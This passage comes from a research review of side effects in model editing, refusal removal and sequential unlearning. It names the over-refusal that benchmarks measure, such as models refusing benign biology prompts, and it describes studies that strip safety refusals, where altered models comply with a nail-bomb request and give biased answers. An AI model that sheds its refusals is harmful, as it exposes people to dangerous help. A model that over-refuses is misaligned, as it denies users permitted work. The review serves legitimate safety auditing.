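The area is also sensitive to a few confident mistakes, and *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticizes it for giving them too much weight. With four answers, an error in first place adds 0.52 to the area and one in last place adds 0.06. If each of the 174 facts contributes one decision, a single error in first place adds 0.033. The paper proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by n instead of k. With four answers, an error in first place then counts four times as much as one in last place, instead of more than eight times.

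### Results after 1,000 edits

The spread in this table is for plain false claims, relative to the unedited model:

| Qwen2.5 7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
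| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but it raised the area 20 times as much as random noise did. Calibration error on MMLU barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.299. We can learn little about judging evidence from the AlphaEdit row, because a model that scores near the 25% expected from guessing is broken in general.

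The result for gentle LoRA held when Anand changed the test. The area rose by 0.135 with reworded questions and by 0.074 on zsRE, although only 66 zsRE facts passed the filter. It rose by 0.118 when the test facts shared no subject or relation with the edits, so the effect isn't limited to facts that resemble the edited ones. In each of these tests, the noise control changed the area by less than 0.002.

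The median score fell by 8.47 with gentle LoRA, meaning that model relied more on its memory, and rose by 1.69 with MEMIT, meaning that model relied more on the passages. The area rose by about the same amount in both, although the practical consequences differ. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have equal areas even when the errors of one are more harmful. The MEMIT model would be riskier for a company worried about planted documents, while the LoRA model would do worse for a company whose documents change every week.

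Anand infers from the opposite shifts that the models lost the ability to tell the situations apart, rather than coming to prefer one kind of answer. The area alone can't show this. For example, a model might score two genuine updates at +6 and +2 and two false claims at −2 and −6, getting all four decisions right. Subtracting 8 from every score makes the model reject both updates and raises the area from 0 to 0.21, but the updates still score above the false claims by the same margin.

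Anand's statistical model of all the score changes gives better evidence. Averaged over the runs with 100 and 1,000 edits, scores for genuine updates fell by 5.2 points relative to scores for false claims with authority under gentle LoRA, and by 1.8 points under MEMIT. With random noise, the difference was less than 0.1 points. Both editing methods therefore made the models more receptive to these false claims relative to genuine updates.

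### Answers with retrieved documents

Score A compares only two fixed answers, but a model might behave differently when it writes freely. To test this, Anand built a collection with a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. A search system retrieved three documents for each question, and every version of the model received the same three.

Accuracy fell from 59.2% (103 of 174 correct) in the unedited model to 47.1% (82 of 174) with gentle LoRA and 45.4% (79 of 174) with MEMIT. Each drop is more than twice its standard error, even if the runs are treated as independent samples.

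Every search returned all three competing documents, so two of the three were always misleading. Anand calls this a stress test, and the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

The paper reports that the rise in area correctly ranked five checkpoints, from two editing methods, by their accuracy with retrieval, with larger rises matching lower accuracy. The two 1,000-edit models above don't fit that pattern. Gentle LoRA had both the larger rise and the higher accuracy, but the two models' accuracy differs by only three questions.

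For individual facts, the size of A after gentle LoRA ranked a failed fact above a successful one 70% of the time, where 50% is chance. With MEMIT, it did so 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the model's confidence before editing. The measure may help an engineer decide whether to release an edited model, but it doesn't reliably show which answers to distrust.

### What each control rules out

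| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests again with no edit | The test software creates differences | No difference |
| Add random noise, matched in size layer by layer | Any change of that size has this effect | Area rose by 0.005 |
| Add random noise at five strengths | The effect is general damage | Less harm than MEMIT, even with MMLU down to 37.25% |
| Give each edit the answer from another edit | The editing process matters, whatever the facts are | The full loss of spread after 100 edits with aggressive LoRA |
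| Rescale the unedited model's probabilities to match the edited model's confidence | The edited model is only less confident overall | Rescaling the scores can't change the area |

Random noise matched in size to the edits is a weak control. It mostly affects directions that ordinary inputs barely use, so it disturbs the model far less than the edits do. Here it hardly raised perplexity.

The runs with stronger noise are a harder test. One of them lowered MMLU to 56.5%, somewhat below MEMIT's 60.5%. It reproduced most of MEMIT's shift toward the passages, with a median change of 1.25 against 1.69, so that shift may be ordinary damage. It did not reproduce the loss of spread on plain false claims, where MEMIT's spread ratio was 0.37 lower than the noise run's (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45). The two ratios did not clearly differ when the passage agreed with the model's memory.

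After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, the real edits reduced the spread to 0.49 of its original value, and edits with shuffled answers reduced it to 0.45. The content of the edits evidently made no difference, so Anand came to treat the reduction as an artifact of fine-tuning and left it out of the main claim. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled versions of aggressive LoRA and MEMIT ruined the model, so they no longer worked as controls.

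Anand lists no shuffled run for gentle LoRA, so the effect of gentle LoRA could also be an artifact of fine-tuning. Whether it is matters for explaining the harm, but matters less to an auditor, because anyone who edits models by fine-tuning gets the artifact along with the edits.

### Is it more than general damage?

Perplexity nearly tripled with gentle LoRA, from 9.80 to 28.96, and had already reached 22.07 after 100 edits. Edit success, locality and MMLU did not reveal the harm, but comparing perplexity with the unedited model's, which takes little compute, would have shown that the model was damaged.

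Anand's reply relies on the strongest noise, which raised perplexity to 25.97. That noise increased the area by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for gentle LoRA, while MMLU fell to 37.25%. But its increase was still more than four fifths of gentle LoRA's, and the noisy model had lower perplexity than the gentle LoRA model. At similar perplexity, then, random damage accounts for most of the harm seen with gentle LoRA.

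MEMIT gives stronger evidence against general damage as the explanation for the harm. Its perplexity was only 11.49, but the area rose more than under the strongest noise. However, MEMIT lost 2.25 points on MMLU, and 5.5 points when the edits came in a different order. Gentle LoRA shows the harm with no loss on MMLU, and MEMIT shows it with little general damage, but neither method meets both conditions.

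The exact match on MMLU is also less precise than it looks. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests that Anand used 400 questions. A score of 62.75% is then 251 right answers, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6275 \times 0.3725}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The error of a before-and-after difference on the same questions is usually smaller, but a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Some damaged models even scored higher than the original: aggressive LoRA reached 66.5% after 100 edits, and the mildest noise in the five-strength test reached 64.5%. The totals also hide any flips among the 400 questions.

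The order of the edits adds further uncertainty. In Mistral, three orders of the same 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. The smallest increase is more than ten times the largest figure for noise, so the evidence that the area rises is convincing, but the size of the rise remains uncertain. For Qwen, the paper reports only one order with gentle LoRA, so the headline figure of 0.107 could vary just as much with edit order. MEMIT's results in Qwen varied less, with increases of 0.102 and 0.107 in two orders.

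### No single layer is responsible

MEMIT changes five weight matrices in Qwen. Anand saved the five changes, reloaded the original model and applied them in different combinations. Each change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03 of its original value, while all five together reduced it to 0.62. Leaving out any one change raised it to between 0.79 and 0.85, undoing about half the effect.

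An engineer who checked the edited layers one at a time would have missed the side effect, probably because MEMIT spreads each edit over all five layers. Anand doesn't report how many edits still worked in the partial models. If edit success fell along with the side effect, the experiment shows only that partly applied edits have weaker effects.

### Perfect edit scores in broken models

Anand ran five combinations of model and editing method with the settings supplied in standard editing software. After 1,000 edits, three scored near chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit in Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT in Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA in Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. *Moir* (2026) explains that locality can miss a collapse because its control questions resemble the edits and so don't test other kinds of abilities.

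The AlphaEdit failure depends on details of the run. When the edits were applied in two other orders, MMLU was 24.5% and 51.75%. It was 57.5% with batches of 200 instead of 100, and 22.75% with batches of 50. To save time, Anand also estimated the key statistics from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. MEMIT used the same reduced statistics, but they may have hurt AlphaEdit more because it uses them to decide which directions are free. The failures are a good reason to measure general ability in every run, but they are weaker evidence that these methods always fail at 1,000 edits.

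### Related experiments

No one appears to have replicated Anand's experiment yet. Research on ordinary fine-tuning offers another explanation for part of the result. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions and tested it on passages that contradicted its memory. The share of answers taken from the passage rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%, while average scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The share also fell for facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

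Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to training examples whose passages repeat what the model already knows, since the model can then answer from memory and ignore the passage. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied text. Gentle LoRA, which is also fine-tuning, moved Qwen toward answering from memory too. MEMIT moved it toward the supplied text, so this explanation can't account for both results.

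Most research on editing and context instead tests whether an edited fact survives contrary text. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, put a short sentence before each prompt about an edited fact. After an edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, for example, the sentence might mention FIBA, the international basketball federation. MEMIT's edit success fell from 90.9% without such a sentence to 69.1% with one related to the old answer and 78.1% with one related to the new answer. Park and colleagues found that the model's internal values for edited facts varied more between contexts after editing than before. If the same happened to unedited facts, it could contribute to the effect Anand measured, but they did not test that.

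How well an edited fact withstands a challenge also depends on the editing method. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of Anand's. The model abandoned facts inserted with AlphaEdit when the researchers told it to examine its beliefs or had a second model argue against them. Training on 40,000 invented documents that supported a fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, produced beliefs that mostly withstood these challenges, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. Some of these models defended the false facts with details from the invented documents. This resistance also makes a model harder to correct if the inserted fact is wrong.

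Removing facts from a model can also make it worse at using those facts when a document supplies them. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) removed facts about invented authors from Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B, then supplied the same facts in the prompt. A model should still be able to use facts supplied this way, for example when a person asks about their own records. All six removal methods reduced this ability, by 15.5% to 100% in Gemma. RMU, which had the best results on the usual removal tests, scored below 0.05 out of 1 in both models. Gemma produced a string of repeated syllables even with the answer in the prompt.

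Peng and colleagues largely repaired this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the prompt contains the removed facts. With three removal methods, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 in Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 in Qwen3, and the facts stayed about as well hidden when the prompt did not contain them. A similar term might protect an edited model's handling of passages about other facts, but it would have to cover misleading passages as well as correct ones.

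## Refusals lost in categories that were not targeted

A medical chatbot has to answer health questions that a general assistant may decline, so its developer may want to weaken refusals in that category alone. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether weakening refusals in one category also weakens them in others. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less in one category, either cybersecurity or physical safety, and then measured refusals in that category and six others.

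### As many refusals lost outside the target as inside it

The first seven rows give the share of prompts that each model refused. The XSTest row is meant to cover harmless requests only.

| Test | Mistral, unedited | Safety targeted | Cybersecurity targeted | Qwen, unedited | Safety targeted | Cybersecurity targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.0% | 36.6% | 64.0% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 91.0% |
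| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 32.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 24.6% |
| XSTest | 42.0% | 34.5% | 44.5% | 51.5% | 10.5% | 47.0% |
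| MMLU accuracy | 59.1% | 58.0% | 59.4% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

When the researchers targeted safety, cybersecurity refusals fell by as many points as safety refusals, about 57 in Mistral and 80 in Qwen. Bias refusals in Mistral also fell by 57 points. Mistral initially refused fewer medical, legal and privacy requests, but it lost about two thirds of those refusals. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.1 points in Mistral and 0.2 in Qwen.

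Targeting cybersecurity reduced refusals in other categories less widely than targeting safety did. Mistral's refusal rate fell 30 points on safety and at most about 6 in any other untargeted category. The mean over the six untargeted categories fell only from 64.5% to 58.1%, so reporting just the average would have hidden most of the safety loss. In Qwen, the largest untargeted losses were 10 points on sensitive content and 7 on safety. But the Qwen runs are not directly comparable, because the researchers trained all of the model's weights when they targeted safety and used LoRA when they targeted cybersecurity. The larger change to the weights could explain some of the wider losses from targeting safety.

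Some of the test sets are small. Bias and toxicity have 200 prompts each, and the medical and legal percentages are consistent with a set of 96. Mistral's fall from 45.8% to 39.6% in that category would then amount to six prompts, which is within sampling error. The falls of 50 points or more are far too large to be sampling error. But the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs, so the losses might be distributed differently across categories in another run.

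### What counted as a refusal

"Refusal" covers two measurements here. In five categories, a judge model decided whether each reply declined or avoided the request. For bias and toxicity, it decided whether the reply was biased or toxic, and any other reply counted as a refusal. Mistral's bias score of 39.5% therefore means the judge found the other 60.5% of replies biased or toxic.

One question described a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asked which was a religious extremist. The unedited Qwen objected to labeling either one. With safety refusals removed, it said some clues pointed to the Muslim friend as the stricter one. The bias scores are thus fairly direct evidence of worse answers, although a single model assigned them.

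In the other five categories, a lower score shows only that the model refused less. When asked how to make a nail bomb, the altered Qwen complied, but it seems to have confused the bomb with nail polish remover. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), refusal and safety scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts. In 92% of those cases, the reply contained no recognizable refusal, but a safety classifier still rated it safe.

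Refusals can also change form. Before training, Qwen answered "Should I put a fork in a wall socket?" with a clear no and a warning about electric shock. After an early attempt at removal with LoRA, it returned a web server's "403 Forbidden" error page. The model still didn't encourage the act, but it no longer gave the warning, and a search for ordinary refusal phrases would probably have missed the reply.

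A measured refusal rate depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the scoring. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* leaves out the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 because the unmodified model refused only 16% to 18% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Mushtaq and colleagues also used version 0.3, and it refused 94% of their safety prompts. A refusal rate therefore means little on its own, and a before-and-after comparison needs the same prompts and the same judge both times.

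### Is it emergent misalignment?

Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread of lost refusals emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for a stranger result, in which training a model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Some researchers explain that result as a change in the model's persona. A model that has only stopped refusing requests may not have changed persona, because it may be doing what people ask without volunteering anything harmful.

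Emergent misalignment in the original sense also seems to be less common than the spread of lost refusals. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for it in 12 open-weight models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and found it consistently in only two. Larger models were more susceptible. The loss of refusals spread beyond the target in both of the 7-billion-parameter models that Mushtaq and colleagues tested. "Loss of refusals outside the target" describes their measurements better than "emergent misalignment", though the biased answers are the strongest sign of something beyond lost refusals.

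### Why MMLU stayed level

The MMLU scores stayed steady partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose checkpoints whose accuracy had dropped by less than 3% on five MMLU subjects. The experiment therefore can't show how often removal leaves general ability intact. The choice of checkpoint also affects the size of the side effect. In Qwen, the probabilities for the first token of the reply moved further from the unedited model's as training went on, including in the untargeted categories.

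This selection makes the case more useful to an auditor because many developers would also stop training when benchmark utility began to fall. They could then release the Mistral model that had lost most of its cybersecurity and bias refusals.

The size of the MMLU loss in Mistral is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the unedited model, 59.1% and 59.7%. A check on five subjects can also miss a larger loss. When the researchers weakened Qwen's safety refusals with ordinary fine-tuning instead, its reported MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 65.5%.

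### Retained examples repaired part of the damage

To limit the spread, the researchers added examples of refusals from the other categories to the training, along with ordinary harmless requests. They tried three mixing ratios and reported the best results:

| Safety targeted | Unedited | Removal alone | With retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
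| Mistral, bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral, privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen, toxicity | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |

The refusal rate in the targeted category stayed low, at 41% in Mistral and 16% in Qwen. Mushtaq and colleagues say the method largely restored refusals in the other categories. In Mistral, this is true of cybersecurity but not of bias, where the refusal rate regained 17 of the 57 percentage points it had lost.

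Adding the same kind of examples to ordinary fine-tuning restored more refusals, bringing bias refusals back to 96% in Mistral and 85% in Qwen. But Qwen's MMLU score was 63.0%, almost 9 points below the unedited model's, and Mistral's cybersecurity refusals rose to 99%, far above the original 67%. An auditor looking only for lost refusals would count that rise as a full repair, even though the model was now refusing requests it used to answer. The retained examples also came from categories the researchers planned to test, so the results are weak evidence about categories that a developer forgets to include.

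### Similar categories and wider damage

Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether they could use the unedited model to predict which categories damage would spread to. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each of 200 prompts per category, found the main direction in which each category's states varied, and compared that direction with the states for other categories. They used layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the computation behind refusals begins around that depth.

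In Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the safety prompts, and the direction for safety was similar to all the other categories. Refusal losses followed the same pattern. This supports testing the most similar categories first, but not skipping the others, because only two categories were targeted and the paper reports no correlation coefficient.

Edits that add refusals also suggest that different categories share mechanisms. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed less than 5% of the weights to make models refuse more in one category. When they targeted crime in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful health requests rose from 50% to 90%, and refusals of harmful legal requests rose from 65% to 100%. MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original. The refusal rates come from one training run and very small prompt sets, apparently with only 10 health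 prompts.

To choose which weights to edit, Kasliwal and colleagues selected the 20% of candidate components that seemed most important for refusal in each category. For two categories, the number of shared components divided by the number in either set averaged 0.571. If s is the share of one set that also belongs to the other, then

$$\frac{s}{2-s} = 0.571, \qquad s \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the components behind refusal were the same across categories, compared with the 20% expected if the sets were unrelated. Part of this overlap could come from the method, which used the same stock phrases for refusing and complying in every category. Still, if categories share most of these components, an edit aimed at one category can easily change refusals in the others.

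Similarity of task may matter as well as similarity of topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spread more readily between subject areas than between tasks. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in other subjects than when doing a different task. If the loss of refusals spreads the same way, a test that varies the topic but always asks for instructions would not show how the loss differs between tasks.

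### Behavior can change while knowledge tests stay level

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* that a single edit with harmful content could make Llama 2's chat model give more unethical answers to other questions on the same topic. The effect on questions about other topics was smaller and sometimes reversed. In one test, MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 46.86% before the edit to 46.82% after it.

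Later work edited behavior directly. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changed how models responded to one moral scenario, and their choices in other scenarios shifted too. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on general knowledge and on judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed within about 1.2 points of the original. Accuracy on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, also held, but that result is doubtful because the paper reports 99.6% for the unedited model, while Kasliwal and colleagues measured 84.4% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

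*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small changes on the same four tests after edits that inserted misinformation or bias. Its figures for unsafe edits, including the error ranges, are identical to those of Huang, Tan and colleagues, so they don't count as a second measurement.

Removing refusals can also affect tasks that no model refuses. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two ordinary models with publicly available versions whose refusals had been removed. All four models predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, and none ever refused. Each altered model predicted rises more often than its original, while stated confidence increased in one and decreased slightly in the other. A complete set of refusal tests would have missed these changes.

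### Two refusal rates for every category

A test that contains only dangerous requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

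Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, combine the rates in a score called Youden's J:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{should refuse}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{should answer})$$

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on biology prompts that kept the task the same and changed only the risk. They scored each model with J, which is zero for a model that always refuses or never refuses. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of the prompts, so it must have refused more than 80% of the benign third. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranked only seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J, 0.79. Even the riskiest main prompts described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right. For a clearer standard, the researchers added 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse.

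J can also stay the same when a model's refusals change. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones before an edit, then 80% and 0% afterward. J is 0.8 both times, although the edited model answers twice as many dangerous requests, so an auditor needs both refusal rates.

The XSTest results of Mushtaq and colleagues show why it matters which prompts a refusal rate covers. The researchers present Qwen's fall from 51.5% to 10.5% as a drop in refusals of harmless requests, which would be an improvement. But the starting figure is surprisingly high, given that *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports 2% for the newer Qwen3 8B. Of XSTest's 450 requests, 200 are dangerous, so a model that handled the full set correctly would refuse 44% of it. If the researchers scored both kinds together, much of the apparent improvement could be a loss of refusals that the model should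 have kept. The single XSTest score that fell during thousands of AlphaEdit edits has the same ambiguity.

Removal can also raise refusals of harmless requests. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a knowledge-removal method that pushed Zephyr 7B's internal state toward refusal raised its refusal score on harmless instructions by 28.9 points, to 37.5. Partial breakdown can distort both rates, as collapse does. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), stronger editing reduced unsafe replies but made the text more repetitive. To guard against this, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* counts a refusal as coherent only if the original model gives it a perplexity below 50.

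Both rates also differ by category. The models in *SSP-Bench* refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 2.5% of those about unethical behavior. An overall average could hide a large rise in one category, as it nearly hid Mistral's 30-point loss on safety. Comparisons between categories also require prompts of similar severity, since more toxic prompts will draw more refusals whatever their topic. Testing each category with the same prompts before and after the edit avoids most of that problem.

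## Repeated removal requests

Developers rarely receive all their removal requests at once. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and publishers may object to the use of their work, as the *New York Times* did when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples and lists sequential requests among the practical problems that limit removal methods. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds safety as a reason for removal, since a model can learn things that help people do harm.

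When removal requests arrive one after another, each removal starts from the model the previous one produced, as in sequential editing. A method can therefore do well on one request and still ruin the model over a series.

### How small losses compound

Suppose every request preserves the same share r of a model's utility. After n requests,

$$U_n = U_0\,r^n$$

If each removal request preserves 97% of the utility the model had before it (r = 0.97), about 54% of the original utility remains after 20 requests (0.97²⁰). For 90% to remain, each request would have to preserve about 99.5%. A test of a single request would then need to detect a loss of about half a percent, which is smaller than the sampling error of many benchmarks.

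The formula assumes that every request costs the same share. In experiments the cost varies a great deal from one request to the next.

### Four requests in a row

MUSE, a benchmark for removal methods, includes BBC news articles published after August 2023, with four predefined groups to remove one after another. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B. They started from SimNPO, a training method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and combined it with ordinary training on text worth keeping. They then added a contrastive term, which pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted text away from those of the retained text:

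$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The table gives the model's score on questions about the retained articles, measured by how far its answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO alone | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With weak contrastive term (λ = 0.3) | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
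| With full contrastive term (λ = 1) | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

After one request, the weak setting looked as good as SimNPO alone, and after two it had the highest score of the three. An engineer who chose a setting at that point would have picked the weak one, which collapsed soon afterward.

Tang and Khanna conclude that weakening the contrastive term makes the loss worse. But removing the term entirely gave a much better final score than the weak setting did, so the loss doesn't steadily worsen as the term gets weaker. They report only one series per setting, and another run might collapse at a different point or not at all.

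The reported loss of retained knowledge is 37.1% for SimNPO and 3.0% with the full term. Both figures are relative to the score after the first request, so the 3.0% excludes any loss from the first removal. The model with the full term was already 0.052 behind at that point.

The better-preserved model also forgot less of the removed articles as the series went on. Tang and Khanna's forgetting score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model does at least as well as one that never saw the articles. The score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 with the full term, but rose from 0.556 to 1.000 with SimNPO alone. The perfect score may partly reflect damage, since a damaged model can also fail to reproduce the removed articles. A combined score for forgetting and retention ended at 0.489 with the full term and 0.460 without it, so the full term's overall advantage was small.

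### Why later requests can cost more

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that repeated removals damage a model. In accumulative decline, each removal reduces the model's utility somewhat, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, earlier removals make later ones more harmful.

To test for the second, they used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, and removed five groups of authors in sequence. For comparison, they removed each group separately from the original model, adjusting the training so that the model forgot roughly the same amount in both cases. Each removal reduced the model's utility more in the sequence than on its own, and the gap grew with later requests. Removing all five groups at once also did less damage than removing them in sequence, so the amount of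 removed material can't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that the model has already partly forgotten the later groups before anyone asks to remove them. By then it gives those answers a lower probability, especially when the groups resemble each other, so removal at the usual strength is too strong.

Gradient ascent in a simple logistic model shows how this could happen. If z is the model's score for the right answer and p is the resulting probability, then

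$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

Gradient ascent pushes an answer's logit z down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The push is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and five times as large when p has fallen to 0.5, so the method pushes harder on an answer the model has already partly forgotten. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for two related datasets, but only for gradient ascent in a logistic model. Their experiment used negative preference optimization (NPO), whose push fades as the model forgets, so the proof doesn't fully explain what they measured.

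Their results for Phi-1.5, a small language model, show how badly the simple formula can fail. NPO with training on retained data lowered utility as follows:

| | Before | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.524 | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |

After the first request, the model retained 92% of its original utility. At that rate, utility after five requests would have been about 0.35, nearly twice the actual figure. The losses grew even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each request to prevent collapse.

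Their own method, ALKN, trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. It unlearns less aggressively when the model has already partly forgotten the text, and it steers successive requests toward different weights. In the same test, utility ended at 0.453, a loss of 13%, although Wuerkaixi and colleagues say that ALKN keeps more than 95% of a model's utility.

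### Hundreds of small requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer series of requests. When they used gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B for a series of 100 requests, accuracy on both the removed and the retained material had dropped sharply after 25 requests, whereas removing everything at once had little effect on the retained material.

The researchers then tested up to 300 removal requests. Their method, FIT, skips repetitive passages, uses a gentler algorithm for text the model relies on heavily, and changes only the quarter of the layers most relevant to each request. In the table, a retention score of 1 means the model matches a reference model trained only on the retained material.

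| Llama 3 8B | Retention, 60 requests | Retention, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.01 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT without its choice of algorithm | 0.82 | 0.07 | 62.4% | 14.1% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

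NPO lost nearly all of the material it was supposed to retain, while its MMLU score fell by less than 8 points. The reduced version of FIT shows the risk of relying on one benchmark even more clearly. Its MMLU score was within 4 points of the reference model's, but it had lost three quarters of its accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

Damage can also shrink as removal requests accumulate. The score for gradient ascent with retained data rose from 0.01 after 60 requests to 0.48 after 300, probably because each request further trained the model on the data to be kept.

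As with batches of edits, the number of requests means little without their size. Xu and colleagues used 300 requests to remove some of 600 short invented texts and keep the rest, so each request contained fewer than two texts on average. One TOFU request in Wuerkaixi and colleagues' test covered 20 questions about each of four authors.

### Projection, and a dispute about earlier remedies

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to stop later removals from disturbing earlier ones. After each request, their method, COP, records the main directions of each layer's inputs when the model reads the removed text. It stores them as the columns of a matrix V and changes every later gradient G to

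$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

As in AlphaEdit, the projected update does not affect inputs that lie within the protected directions. AlphaEdit protects facts that the model should keep, whereas COP protects text that it has already forgotten. Without this protection, a later update could restore the text, or suppress it further and harm other abilities.

After five TOFU requests, each covering two authors, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B had these utility scores. The original model scored 0.599.

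| Removal method | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 |

The gains for SimNPO and NPO are modest, and the projection may not account for all of the difference between the columns. In the 3-billion-parameter model, NPO scored 0.658 without projection and 0.614 with it after the first request, when there was nothing yet to protect. Belieni and colleagues chose the training settings separately for the two versions, which probably explains that gap. They also ran each setting only once.

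COP may not last through a long series of requests either. Each request can use up to 256 directions in a layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could run out of directions after eight requests. Using fewer directions per request would allow more requests but weaken the protection.

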